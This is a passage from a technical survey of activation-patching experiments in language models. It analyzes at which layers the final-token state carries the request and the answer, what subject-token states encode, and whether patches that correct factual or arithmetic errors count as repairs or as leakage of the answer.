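Capitals avoid this problem. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested capitals and nine other relations in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. Each donor differed from its recipient in both subject and relation. They replaced the final-token states at all layers up to a chosen one. This has the same effect on the next-word prediction as patching the chosen layer alone, because no other position can attend to the final token. The table shows the rates for four of the relations, averaged over each range of layers.

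| Donor's request | Applied to recipient's subject, layers 9–17 | Donor's answer, layers 9–17 | Applied to recipient's subject, layers 18–32 | Donor's answer, layers 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Country's currency | 91.3% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 95.3% |
| Musician's instrument | 87.5% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 93.3% |
| Product's maker | 82.3% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 92.9% |

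With patches in the first four layers, neither outcome occurred. The late figures for currencies add up to more than 100%, presumably because countries that share a currency count toward both columns.

Wang and colleagues also patched middle-layer states into prompts that contain a subject but no request, such as "Given France,". For most relations, the model recalled the attribute about as often as it did with the full question, but it did worse on some, such as company CEOs. In these prompts, the patched state supplied the whole request, and the recipient's layers used the recipient's own subject to retrieve the answer.

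### How the switch lines up with extraction

In their study of multilingual models, Fierro and colleagues patched hidden states between 1,000 sampled pairs of English prompts that differed in subject and relation. With "The capital of France is" as the donor and "The language spoken in Germany is" as the recipient, patches in the middle layers tended to produce "Berlin", and patches in later layers "Paris". This change coincided with peaks in the English extraction rate, an independent estimate of the layers where a block writes the predicted word into the final-token state.

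This agreement helps answer a doubt about the logit lens, which can miss an answer that the state holds in another form. Fierro and colleagues argue that if the state had contained Paris at earlier layers, patches from those layers would have produced it. The recipient's upper layers are the same as the donor's, so they should be able to use any form of the answer that the donor's could.

The argument rules out a strong hidden answer but not a weak one. After a middle-layer patch, the recipient's attention still extracts Berlin from "Germany", which would outweigh a weak trace of Paris in the patched state. Patching therefore identifies the layer at which the donor's answer starts to control the output, which may be later than the layer where the answer first appears. A weak trace could matter more when a patch corrects an error, because the donor's answer is then the same word as the recipient's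 correct answer. The trace would add to what the recipient extracts instead of competing with it.

Two further designs varied the language, always with an English donor. In one, the prompts shared a relation but differed in subject and language, as with "France's capital is" and the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". The models often named the capital of the recipient's country in English. EuroLLM, which has 42 layers, did so in 34% of the Spanish pairs and 76% of the Korean ones. No model named the capital of the donor's country in the recipient's language in more than 9% of pairs for any language. The state at those layers thus specified that the answer should be a capital, in English, but did not yet specify which capital.

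The other design kept the subject and changed the relation and the language. Patching the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is" led EuroLLM to name the capital in Spanish in 42% of pairs. This result alone doesn't show whether the state carried the request or the idea of Paris without a language. The second is unlikely, because a language-free Paris should have produced "París" in the previous design, and that almost never happened. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the relation reaches the final token first, then the output language, and then the answer.

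This order held for EuroLLM and XGLM. In mT5, which has a separate encoder to read the input, the relation and the language arrived in about the same layers. The researchers suggest that mT5 does not need to collect them in stages because every decoder layer can access the encoder's finished output.

### Request before answer in four models

Agarwal directly measured the gap in depth between the request and the answer in four models. In the first experiment, some donors had the same subject as the recipient but a different relation. For example, when the donor was "The official language of France is" and the recipient was "The capital of France is", an output of "French" counted as a transfer of the relation. Other donors had the same relation but a different subject, such as "The capital of Japan is", and an output of "Tokyo" counted as a transfer of the answer. Agarwal tested every second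 layer and defined the onset of each kind of transfer as the first of two consecutive tested layers with a transfer rate above 0.4.

In the first comparison, "French" is also the donor's answer, so copying could produce it. The wrong-entity control therefore uses a donor about another country, such as Japan, so a copied answer would be "Japanese". The last three columns give this control's results at the layer where the request transferred best.

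| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Answer onset | Best layer in control | Donor's request on recipient's subject | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 14 | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 26 | 81% | 0% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 20 | 86% | 11% |

The relation starts to transfer 10 to 16 layers before the answer does. This gap depends heavily on the threshold, shrinking to 4 to 10 layers at a threshold of 0.5 and growing to 10 to 20 at 0.2. Almost all of the variation comes from the relation, whose onset moves by 8 to 10 layers between those two thresholds, while the answer's onset moves by at most 2. The relation seems to transfer gradually and the answer suddenly. The answer's onset matters more for our purposes and is better established.

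In the second experiment, the both-change transplant, the donor's answer overtook the donor's request within two layers of the answer onset in every model. A separate test at the subject token showed that the subject was already available there in the early layers, so the delay is not due to missing information.

Decoders give similar depths. Agarwal's answer onset in Llama-3-8B is layer 20. Gupta and colleagues found that single-token answers reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking at about the same layer in that model. The two studies used different facts, so the close match may be partly luck. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the translation task described earlier. With patches at layers 12 to 16, Llama 2 7B expressed the recipient's word in the donor's output language, and with patches from layer 17, it produced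 the donor's word. An inspection prompt could decode the donor's word from layer 16.

The staging also appears when a model calculates an answer instead of recalling it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama adds a number of days to a weekday. In 81% of cases, replacing the final-token state at layer 15 changed the number of days but not the starting day. The starting day seems to reach the final token only at about layer 18.

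The onset layer may differ from the layers where the relevant computation happens. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), which studies whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory, points out that patching a whole state shows by which layer information is fully present, but not which components put it there. In Llama 3.1 8B, such patches suggested that the instruction about which source to use took effect after layer 16, but finer experiments traced this effect to attention in layers 13 to 16.

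### When the recipient's subject stops mattering

If the final-token state already holds the answer, replacing the hidden state at an earlier token should not change the output. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this with 194 capitals in three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, each with 32 layers. For example, they asked "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the state was replaced in the lower two thirds of the layers, and "Rome" when it was replaced in the top third.

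They also replaced the states at all positions before the last with random vectors of the same length. When they did this in roughly the top 30% of layers, accuracy on capitals matched the normal level, so the models no longer needed the states at earlier positions by that depth.

The models have little chance to correct a late patch, because they barely use the subject's position in these layers. The final-token state may not yet hold the finished word "Rome". It could still hold Italy and the request for its capital, which MLPs would then combine. Either way, a state patched in from another prompt at this depth carries that prompt's subject.

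This depth varies by task. On sums of single-digit numbers, a model trained for mathematics depended on the earlier token positions until about the last 10% of its layers.

### What late patches imply about corrected errors

States from Agarwal's unrelated prompts overwrote the recipient's output in 92% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, at the layer where they had the greatest effect. Random vectors produced a donor-like outcome in less than 1% of cases. So the late layers pass on whatever the patched state specifies, even when it has nothing to do with the prompt, and disruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

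Swapping in a hidden state from a late layer changes more than the top predicted word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped states between contexts in Llama-3.2-3B. After late-layer swaps, at least 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the context that supplied the state.

A late patch from a successful run should therefore correct a wrong answer almost whatever caused it. To see how little we learn from such a correction, let $F_1, F_2, \dots$ be the faults that might have caused an error. After a successful patch, the probability of fault $F_i$ is

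$$P(F_i \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(F_i)\,P(\text{success} \mid F_i)}{\sum_j P(F_j)\,P(\text{success} \mid F_j)}$$

Suppose three faults are equally likely: a poor state at the subject, a request that never reached the final token, and extraction of the wrong attribute. If a late patch succeeds 95% of the time in all three cases, each fault still has a probability of one third afterward. If a middle-layer patch succeeds 80% of the time when the request is at fault and 10% of the time otherwise, a success raises the probability of a faulty request to $0.8/(0.8+0.1+0.1) = 0.8$. These success rates are invented, but the contrast between them follows from the transplants, because a late state carries the answer while a middle-layer state carries a request and needs the recipient to supply the rest.

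A late patch may still fail if the fault lies above the patched layer. Datta and colleagues located letter-counting errors in the last two layers, for example, and a patch below those layers would leave them in place. A late patch can therefore be more informative when it fails than when it succeeds.

To test for repair, a researcher should patch the final-token state at a layer where it carries the request but not yet the answer. In Llama-3-8B with Agarwal's prompts, these are roughly layers 14 to 16. Patches at layer 20 or above mostly test whether the donor had the answer.

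### How far the layer numbers carry over

The final-token state began to carry the answer at layer 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, or from just over half to almost 90% of the model's depth. The studies used different tasks and thresholds, so some of the spread may come from the methods, but the depth ranges from 62% to 89% across Agarwal's four models alone. A rule that the last third of the layers carry the answer would be wrong for about a quarter of the layers in Qwen2.5-3B. In Llama 2 70B, the request transferred best within layers 39 to 43 for every task, so a researcher who tested only every tenth layer could easily miss most of the effect. Anyone studying errors in a particular model has to measure how the effect varies by layer in that model.

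The wording of the prompt and the type of fact also matter. Agarwal uses eight short templates with 12 to 33 items each. Three concern facts about the world, and the other five ask for grammatical forms or opposites. Wang and colleagues found the reverse order for past tenses and comparatives in Mistral-7B, where the word affected the final-token state before the relation did. Agarwal reports averages over the templates, which could hide such exceptions. Wang and colleagues also found a smaller gap when the relation came before the subject in the prompt. Longer answers may also shift the profile, since their first token appears later in the tuned lens than a single-token answer does.

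The largest model in these studies is Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and most of the others have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable, and no transplant study here shows whether they represent the request and the answer separately in the same way.

The researchers mostly chose facts that the models already recalled, which is the most important limitation for studies of errors. Fierro and colleagues, for instance, analyzed only the facts that XGLM completed correctly, which were 44% of the English ones and 5% of the Ukrainian ones. This does little to weaken the estimates of when the answer arrives, because the donor in a correction experiment is also a successful run. It is a bigger problem for the claim that middle-layer patches lead to repair, which depends on the recipient. A recipient that normally recalls the capital of France has a usable state at "France"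 and upper layers that can extract Paris from it, while one that answers "Lyon" may lack one or the other.

These multilingual experiments came closest to a repair in the pairs with the same relation. In XGLM and EuroLLM, patching in the middle-layer state from an English prompt raised the probability of the recipient's own correct answer in some languages, even though the donor prompt was about a different subject. The English request apparently worked better than the one the model had formed in the other language. But the models already answered these prompts correctly, so the patch had no wrong answers to correct.

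## Does a subject-token state carry the answer or only the subject?

When a final-token transplant produces the donor's answer, that answer came from the patched state. If a subject-token transplant has the same result, the simpler explanation is that the patch changed which subject the question is about.

The clearest case is a patch before the first layer, where replacing the embedding of "France" with that of "Japan" is equivalent to typing "Japan" into the prompt. The embedding need not encode any capital, because every layer that could look one up runs after the patch. The donor-answer rate can therefore reach 100% even if the patched state doesn't contain the answer. If the subject has several tokens, the researcher has to replace all of them. Swapping only the last token of "North Korea" for the last token of "South Africa" would turn the question into one about North Africa.

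The argument gradually weakens in later layers. A state from layer 3 may contain little more than the embedding does, while a state from layer 15 may contain many facts about Japan, such as its capital and currency. Patching in either state should make the model output "Tokyo", so the donor-answer rate can't show at which layer the state begins to contain facts as well as the subject's identity.

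### Subject-token and final-token transplants compared

Agarwal ran both kinds of transplant on the same 83 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair shared a relation but differed in subject, and a transplant succeeded if the model gave the donor's answer. The table shows the ranges across the four models.

| Position of the patch | Early and middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | 90–100% | 2–4% |
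| Final token | about 2.4% | 88–97% |

The two success rates crossed at layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 24 to 26 of 32 in Phi-2, and at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. The final-token state begins to carry the answer at roughly the same layers.

Agarwal concludes that the model has the answer early but routes it to the final token late. But the early successes show only that the subject's identity is available, because a state that encoded the subject without its capital would succeed just as often. The late failures don't show what the state contains either, because the final token has already received the information it uses from the subject. At that point, even a state that encoded "Tokyo" would have almost no effect on the output.

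### Counting the attributes in a state

One way to separate identity from stored facts is to decode the subject's state layer by layer, as Geva and colleagues did when they compared its top fifty tokens with Wikipedia passages about the subject. They call the share that matches the attributes rate. If $T_{50}$ is the set of top tokens, and $A_s$ is the set of tokens in the passages about subject $s$, without common words and word fragments, the rate at layer $\ell$ is

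$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50}(h_s^{\ell}) \cap A_s|}{50}$$

In the middle and upper layers, the rate was much higher at the subject's last token than at its first token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt.

The rate was far lower for the embeddings. When Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a subject's tokens, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using the best single token embedding for each subject raised the average to only 19.3% and 28.6%. A state transplanted from the upper layers therefore brings many more decodable attributes than one transplanted at the input.

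The rate measures how many of the decoded words are related to the subject, whether or not they include the answer. If the answer is Tokyo, a state for Japan that decoded to Kyoto, sushi and the yen would still score well, so a researcher should also record the answer's rank. The measure also depends on the logit lens, which decodes early layers poorly, so part of the rise across layers may reflect better decoding rather than more attributes. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more reliable.

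The subject's identity needs to be measured separately from its attributes. Morand and colleagues trained a decoder that writes out a subject's name from a state at any layer, so a researcher can use it alongside the attributes rate. If the name is recoverable but the attributes rate is low, the state probably carries little beyond identity. If the name is recoverable and the rate is high, the recipient could have used either the identity or the attributes.

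### Asking the recipient for something else

A subject-token state might contain only the attribute that its own prompt is about. To test this, the researcher can use a recipient prompt about a different attribute. For example, the donor could be "The currency of Japan is" and the recipient "The capital of France is". If the state at "Japan" carried only the yen, the patched model should have trouble producing "Tokyo".

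Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. They replaced the states at the recipient's subject, in layers 0 to 14, with averaged states of another subject, taken from prompts about an unrelated relation. In 92.4% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the relation and the template, the model then predicted the same word as it does when the new subject is in the text. The figure for capitals was about 97%. In one of the two templates, the relation comes after the subject, so the donor's request could not have influenced the transplanted state.

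These results rule out a state that holds only the answer to the donor's question. They are compatible with a state that holds just "Japan", from which the recipient looks up Tokyo, and with one that holds Tokyo, the yen and the Japanese language, from which the recipient selects Tokyo. Because the patch covered fifteen layers at once, the results don't show which of those layers would have been enough.

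*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) provides some evidence that a subject-token state carries many attributes. The paper studies attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads read the subject and write the same attributes to the final token, whichever attribute the prompt is about. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promoted "basketball". Another promoted several facts about a country together, such as its currency and cities.

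An attention head may supply the answer even if the subject-token state doesn't carry it. Geva and colleagues examined the weights of the heads in layers where attention extracted the answer. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Such a head could produce "basketball" from a state that contained only Michael Jordan's name.

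### How much of the response transfers

A changed top answer doesn't tell us how closely the patched run resembles a run on the rewritten prompt. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured this directly. One of their examples concerns two pieces of software, SLIB and JDeveloper:

1. Take two questions about SLIB's programming language, replace "SLIB" with "JDeveloper", and record how the hidden states change halfway through the model.
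2. Add this change to the states of a question about SLIB's developer, and run the remaining layers.
3. Measure how far the model shifts between "Oracle Corporation", JDeveloper's developer, and "Java", its programming language.
4. Compare this with the shift when "JDeveloper" replaces "SLIB" in the text of the developer question.

The shift is a change in a contrast $c$, the log-probability of the answers to the question asked minus that of the answers to the other question. Rewriting the text changes $c$ by $\delta c$, and the transplant changes it by $\widehat{\delta c}$, so the error is $|\widehat{\delta c} - \delta c|$. Predicting no change gives the baseline error $|\delta c|$.

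In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the transplant lowered the average error by 45%, from 2.869 nats to 1.572. In Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the error by 49%. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was only 22% at first, but 58% to 68% in a later experiment that restored the special token that normally starts the model's input.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the transplant reproduced the part of the response that depends on the question. Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper could make "Oracle Corporation" likelier after both questions, simply because Oracle is strongly associated with JDeveloper. This is the shared part. The selective part moves each question toward its own answer. If $\delta c_1$ and $\delta c_2$ are the changes for the developer and language questions, then

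$$\text{selective} = \frac{\delta c_1 + \delta c_2}{2}, \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{\delta c_1 - \delta c_2}{2}$$

The sum isolates the selective part because "Oracle Corporation" counts positively in the first question and negatively in the second. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Developer question | Language question | Selective part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
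| Transplant | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The transplant is off by 1 on each change, whereas predicting no change would be off by 3 and 1. So the transplant halves the average error but reproduces none of the selective part.

A subject-token patch may make "Paris" likelier because it strengthens everything associated with France, without the model having selected the capital. Something similar happened in the small models. On the original set of questions, without the opening token, the transplant removed 49% of Llama-3.2-1B's overall error but increased the error in the selective part by 11.4%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the selective error fell by 8.7%, but the confidence interval included zero. The error in the shared part fell by 34% to 62% in the small models. Applying the same patch to a question about France's currency would help detect this broader effect, since "Paris" shouldn't gain as much there.

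The transplant worked better in the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered the selective error on new entities by 34% to 36%. The change recorded for a different replacement lowered it by at most 5%. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded the change from neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X." and added it at the subject's tokens in both questions. This lowered the selective error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. The added change was identical for both questions, so only the receiving question could have determined which answer it favored. This supports the view that the answer depends partly on how the model processes the receiving question, although the result was weakest in Llama-3.2-1B.

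Chen and colleagues caution against comparing their figures directly with Wang and Xu's much higher ones. Wang and Xu kept only facts that the models could recall and scored the top answer, while Chen and colleagues chose their facts without checking what the models knew. In the small models, the scored answers together often had less than a ten-thousandth of the total probability. Their main transplant also changed the positions after the subject, so it didn't patch the subject token alone.

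They also varied the depth of the transplant, using a version that aligns the subject's tokens one to one. It removed 100% of the error at the input, where it is equivalent to rewriting the text, but only 46% to 70% halfway through the model. Transfer was thus most complete where the model had not yet processed the state, consistent with the input-layer argument.

### Blocking further work on the subject

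If a transplanted state contains only the subject's identity, later layers have to add the attributes, so blocking that step should stop the donor's answer from appearing.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a version of this test for GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject with noise, then restored its clean state at one layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. They then repeated the restoration with the MLP contributions at that token fixed at their values from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing the attention contributions instead did not produce this pattern.

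The test suggests that low-layer states depend on later MLPs to supply the facts, and that higher-layer states already contain what those MLPs would add. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J. Attention at the subject had a strong effect in that model's earliest layers, but the test again suggested that attention was not an important route for recalling facts.

The procedure needs a change for a cross-subject transplant, such as copying Japan's state into a prompt about France. If we hold the later MLPs to their values from the unpatched run, they keep adding France's attributes to the copied state, and "Tokyo" may fail to appear because "Paris" competes with it. Setting the MLP contributions to zero avoids this competition but produces unusual states.

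The lock that Hochman and colleagues use offers another option. Locking Japan's state from the patched layer upward prevents both MLPs and attention from adding anything at that position. Blocking attention as well matters for Qwen-based models, in which Choe and colleagues found that the earliest attention blocks contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Suppose 100 transplants at each of two layers gave these invented results:

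| Layer | Donor's answer without a lock | Donor's answer with a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 12 |
| 14 | 95 | 88 |

The two layers look alike without the lock, but adding it eliminates 84 of the successes at layer 2. This suggests that those states held the subject's identity and needed further processing to produce the answer. Most states at layer 14 did not need further processing.

Neither result is conclusive. At layer 2, the lock also gives later attention blocks a state in a format they don't normally receive, which may cause some of the failures. When Geva and colleagues fed early subject states to the later attention blocks, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%, but using states from after the first layer instead of embeddings recovered much of the loss. At layer 14, an attention head with the right mapping in its weights, or an MLP at the final token, could turn "Japan" into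 "Tokyo" despite the lock.

### Transplanting one attribute at a time

Transplanting the whole state moves the subject's identity and all its attributes together. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a researcher can move a single attribute in Llama 2 7B, using a benchmark that covers five kinds of subject, including cities.

Suppose the recipient is "Paris is in the continent of" and the donor is "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher looks for a part of the hidden state, such as a set of directions, that encodes the continent. Copying only this part from Tokyo to Paris should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". Two scores measure this:

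- Cause is the share of transplants in which the chosen attribute changes to the donor's.
- Iso is the share in which the subject's other attributes stay the same.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. A whole-state transplant that worked perfectly would score 50, with a Cause of 100 and an Iso of 0, because it would change every attribute. Whole-state transplants actually scored about 40. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this baseline should fail, since the benchmark requires the other attributes to stay unchanged. A low score here is therefore not evidence that whole-state transplants don't work.

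The best method learned its directions by training on both goals at once, and scored 60.1 on subjects not in its training data. The table shows its results for cities not in that data, in percent. The last column shows how often a linear probe on the layer-7 state predicted the attribute of a city not in the probe's training data.

| Attribute | Cause | Iso | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2 | 92.1 | 96 |
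| Country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 78 |
| Time zone | 62.4 | 92.9 | 68 |
| Language | 51.7 | 86.4 | 60 |
| Latitude | 47.6 | 91.4 | 18 |
| Longitude | 46.0 | 93.1 | 13 |

The probes reached 100% accuracy on all of these attributes when tested on new sentences about cities they had been trained on. For latitude, most of that accuracy must have come from memorizing the cities.

The transplants are good evidence that a city's state is more than an indivisible label. If it were only a label, transplanting part of it could not change the continent and leave the language alone. But the transplanted part might not contain the word "Asia", only a clue about the region that later layers turn into a continent. *Whose Effect Is It?* argues that learning the directions from the outputs they are supposed to produce can inflate the measured effect. Testing on new cities reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

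Attributes became easier to separate in deeper layers. For a city's country, Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, but Iso rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, and the combined score peaked at layer 16 of 32. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the best site for a city's language at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some pairs, such as country and language, remained hard to separate, and all five supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs.

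### Repairing a stage or inserting its output

These cross-subject tests help establish what a subject-token state contains, but none can demonstrate a repair, because they replace the recipient's subject. A patch that corrects "Lyon" to "Paris" at this position requires a donor prompt that is also about France but has a different state there. The subject-token state depends only on the subject and the words before it, so two prompts that both begin with "France" have identical states at that token, and patching between them does nothing.

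Suppose the recipient fails because its early layers never added Paris to its state for France. A state from layer 15 of another prompt about France has the full range of France's attributes, and patching it in corrects the answer. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as a repair.

The argument for calling the patch a repair is that the patched state doesn't determine the output. The same state for France would lead to "Paris", "euro" or "French", depending on the question. The recipient still has to process the question and select one of the subject's many attributes, which is a substantial part of recall. On this view, the patch restores one faulty stage, and the later stages then work normally.

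The subject-token patch can be called an insertion because the stage that should have retrieved facts about France from the weights never ran correctly, and the patch supplied those facts, including Paris. The corrected answer doesn't show that the recipient could ever have retrieved them itself. A late final-token patch also supplies the output of a failed stage and leaves the remaining layers to finish, but it supplies only one fact, while the subject-token patch supplies many.

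I think "leakage" and "repair" are both accurate, but they describe different stages. The patch inserts the output of the stage that builds the attributes, which is leakage, but the recipient still carries out extraction itself, which is repair. Either label alone leaves out one of these stages, so it is better to report which stage the patch replaced and which stages the recipient still had to perform.

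Patching at a lower layer can sometimes show whether the state carries the answer or only the subject. If a state from layer 4 corrects the error, and locking it there removes the correction, the recipient's own layers probably built the missing attributes from a better starting point. Both sides should accept that as a repair. If the correction requires a state from layer 15 and survives the lock, the attributes probably came with the patch. In that case, the fault was below layer 15 and the recipient could still extract the answer, but the patch doesn't show why the attributes were missing.

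*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that some models that answer questions about images recall facts less well than the language models they are built on, because they identify the subject of an image too late for the layers that would normally retrieve facts about it. Patching in subject states from the underlying language model recovered performance. Those states may have carried mainly the subject's identity, which the recall layers then used to retrieve the facts, or they may have already carried the facts, bypassing those layers. Prompting the models to reason step by step also recovered performance, without any state from another model. This suggests that the models could retrieve the facts themselves, which favors the first explanation, but it doesn't show what the patched states contained.

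## Did patches that corrected wrong answers carry the answer?

Most of the transplants so far used prompts the model already answered correctly. Several other studies patched failing runs and got the right answer. Some took their donors from the same question, some from another question, and some used averages over hundreds of prompts. The choice of donor largely determines what each correction can show.

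### A wording that the model could not use

Jang and colleagues deliberately produced errors by training language models on 1,000 invented capitals in a single wording, "The capital of X is Y", and then asking for them in other wordings. Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, named the capital 99.5% of the time when the prompt repeated the training wording, but never when the prompt was "- Capital of X:". Training on the same statements for four times as long made no difference.

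The failing copy had the new facts but lacked a way to retrieve them through the "- Capital of X:" prompt. A second copy received identical training on those facts and answered the prompt 97.7% of the time. Before that training, the second copy had seen other capitals in five wordings, while the failing copy had seen them only as statements.

Jang and colleagues then replaced the final-token state of the failing prompt. The table shows how often the model produced the right capital, averaged over eight training runs. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

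| Donor prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, training wording | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fact, training wording | 94.8% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| "The currency of X is" | 94.8% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 89.5% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leakage can't explain these figures. At layer 4, with a donor about a different fact, the model named the recipient's own capital 95.1% of the time, so the donor's capital accounts for at most 4.9% of the outputs. The currency prompts had no answer to leak, because this training did not include currencies for the invented countries. Little of the correction depended on anything specific to the fact, since donors about the same fact did 1.2 percentage points better than donors about a different one at layer 4, and 7.8 points better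 at layer 6.

The states carried different information at different depths. At layer 0, the patch replaces the colon with the word "is", which has the same effect as typing that word into the prompt. At layer 4, a state from "The weather today is" still restored most of the answers, so the word "is" explains most of the correction there too. By layer 6, the weather state no longer worked, but states from prompts about a country still restored 70% to 78% of the answers. The country states must have contained more than the last word, but the additional information wasn't specific to the particular fact or to capitals.

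A single direction had much of the same effect. Jang and colleagues subtracted the average final-token state for "The value of X:" from the one for "The value of X is". Adding the difference to the failing prompt's state raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. One vector can't specify a different capital for each of 300 countries, so the run that received it must have retrieved them. When the researchers removed this direction from the vector that had restored the answers, accuracy fell to 1.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing it left accuracy at 94.4%, so that model can reach the same result in other ways. It also answered the failing prompt correctly 60.3% of the time without any patch.

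The patches covered only layers 0 to 6, where we would not expect a final-token state to hold an answer yet. A late patch from the same fact might well have carried the answer. The fault is also unusually clear, partly because the researchers created it. Patching the last token of the country's name restored nothing at any layer, which suggests that the hidden state there was not the problem.

This is the clearest repair among the studies of factual recall, but the failure it repairs was artificial. The models have between 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each fact appeared about eleven times, always in the same wording. Pretraining text gives the capital of France in many wordings, so when a pretrained model answers "Lyon", the cause is probably different. Jang and colleagues say their account does not cover every failure to retrieve a fact.

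### Correct and false runs of the same prompt

Akarlar studied errors that arise without special training. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, with some randomness in word choice. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For instance, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon".

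Correct and false runs of the same prompt have identical hidden states up to the end of the prompt, so copying one of those states between runs would change nothing. Akarlar therefore patched at the first generated token, which may already be part of the donor run's answer.

The two runs differ at that position only because the model chose different first tokens, so anything the donor's state could add depends on the token the model had just written in the donor run. If that token began "Naypyidaw", a successful patch shows that the model can finish the name once it has started it, which is not evidence of a repair.

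The results by layer are compatible with leakage. The best layer, 24 of 28, produced the 33.3% correction rate. Patching the first layer, where the state contains little besides the token just written, still corrected 25% of runs. Patching four consecutive steps at layer 20 corrected 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for a single step in the same experiment. Leakage could also explain this difference, because each later state comes from a run that has written more of its correct answer. Akarlar instead takes the difference to mean that a model needs sustained intervention to escape a false continuation.

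Leakage may not account for every correction. Only 4 of the 27 prompts were plain factual questions, and 13 contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". A good reply to a false-premise prompt doesn't have to start with the correction. In Akarlar's example, the correct and false continuations both begin with "it", so the states at that token would also be identical and the patch could not have any effect.

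The size of the effect is also unclear. The best of the 28 layers corrected 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for donors from other prompts. This difference has a p-value of 0.056, without correcting for having picked the best layer. The average over all layers was 16.0%. At layer 20, the same single-step patch corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of runs in three experiments, which suggests how much the figures vary by chance with 24 trials.

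Akarlar classified outputs as correct, hallucinated or other by searching for words specific to the recipient's prompt. If a patch from a prompt about Kazakhstan had made the model answer the Myanmar prompt with "Astana", the output would normally have counted as "other". The published rates therefore don't show how often a patch from another prompt carried over that prompt's answer.

There is also no decoder evidence about the answer. Akarlar trained a probe on the state at the end of the prompt, and its predictions correlated at 0.78 with how often the model answered falsely. But the correlation was not significant within the false-premise prompts or within the prompts about invented entities, so the probe mostly detected what kind of prompt it was given.

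### From written reasoning to a direct answer

Mehrafarin and colleagues corrected a model's errors on arithmetic word problems, whose answers it has to work out rather than recall. They copied single hidden states from step-by-step solutions into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of 1,319 problems with step-by-step reasoning and 8.7% when it answered directly.

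They report that patching recovered the right answer for 99.5% of problems. This figure counts a problem as recovered if at least one patch worked, and they tried a state from every token of the reasoning at about half of the model's layers. A typical chain had about 170 tokens, so there were roughly 2,700 attempts per problem. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

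$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2% per patch would recover more than 99% of problems with $n = 2{,}700$. They are not independent, and the actual success rate was much higher, about one in four. Still, we can infer little about what a typical state contains from a 99.5% recovery rate.

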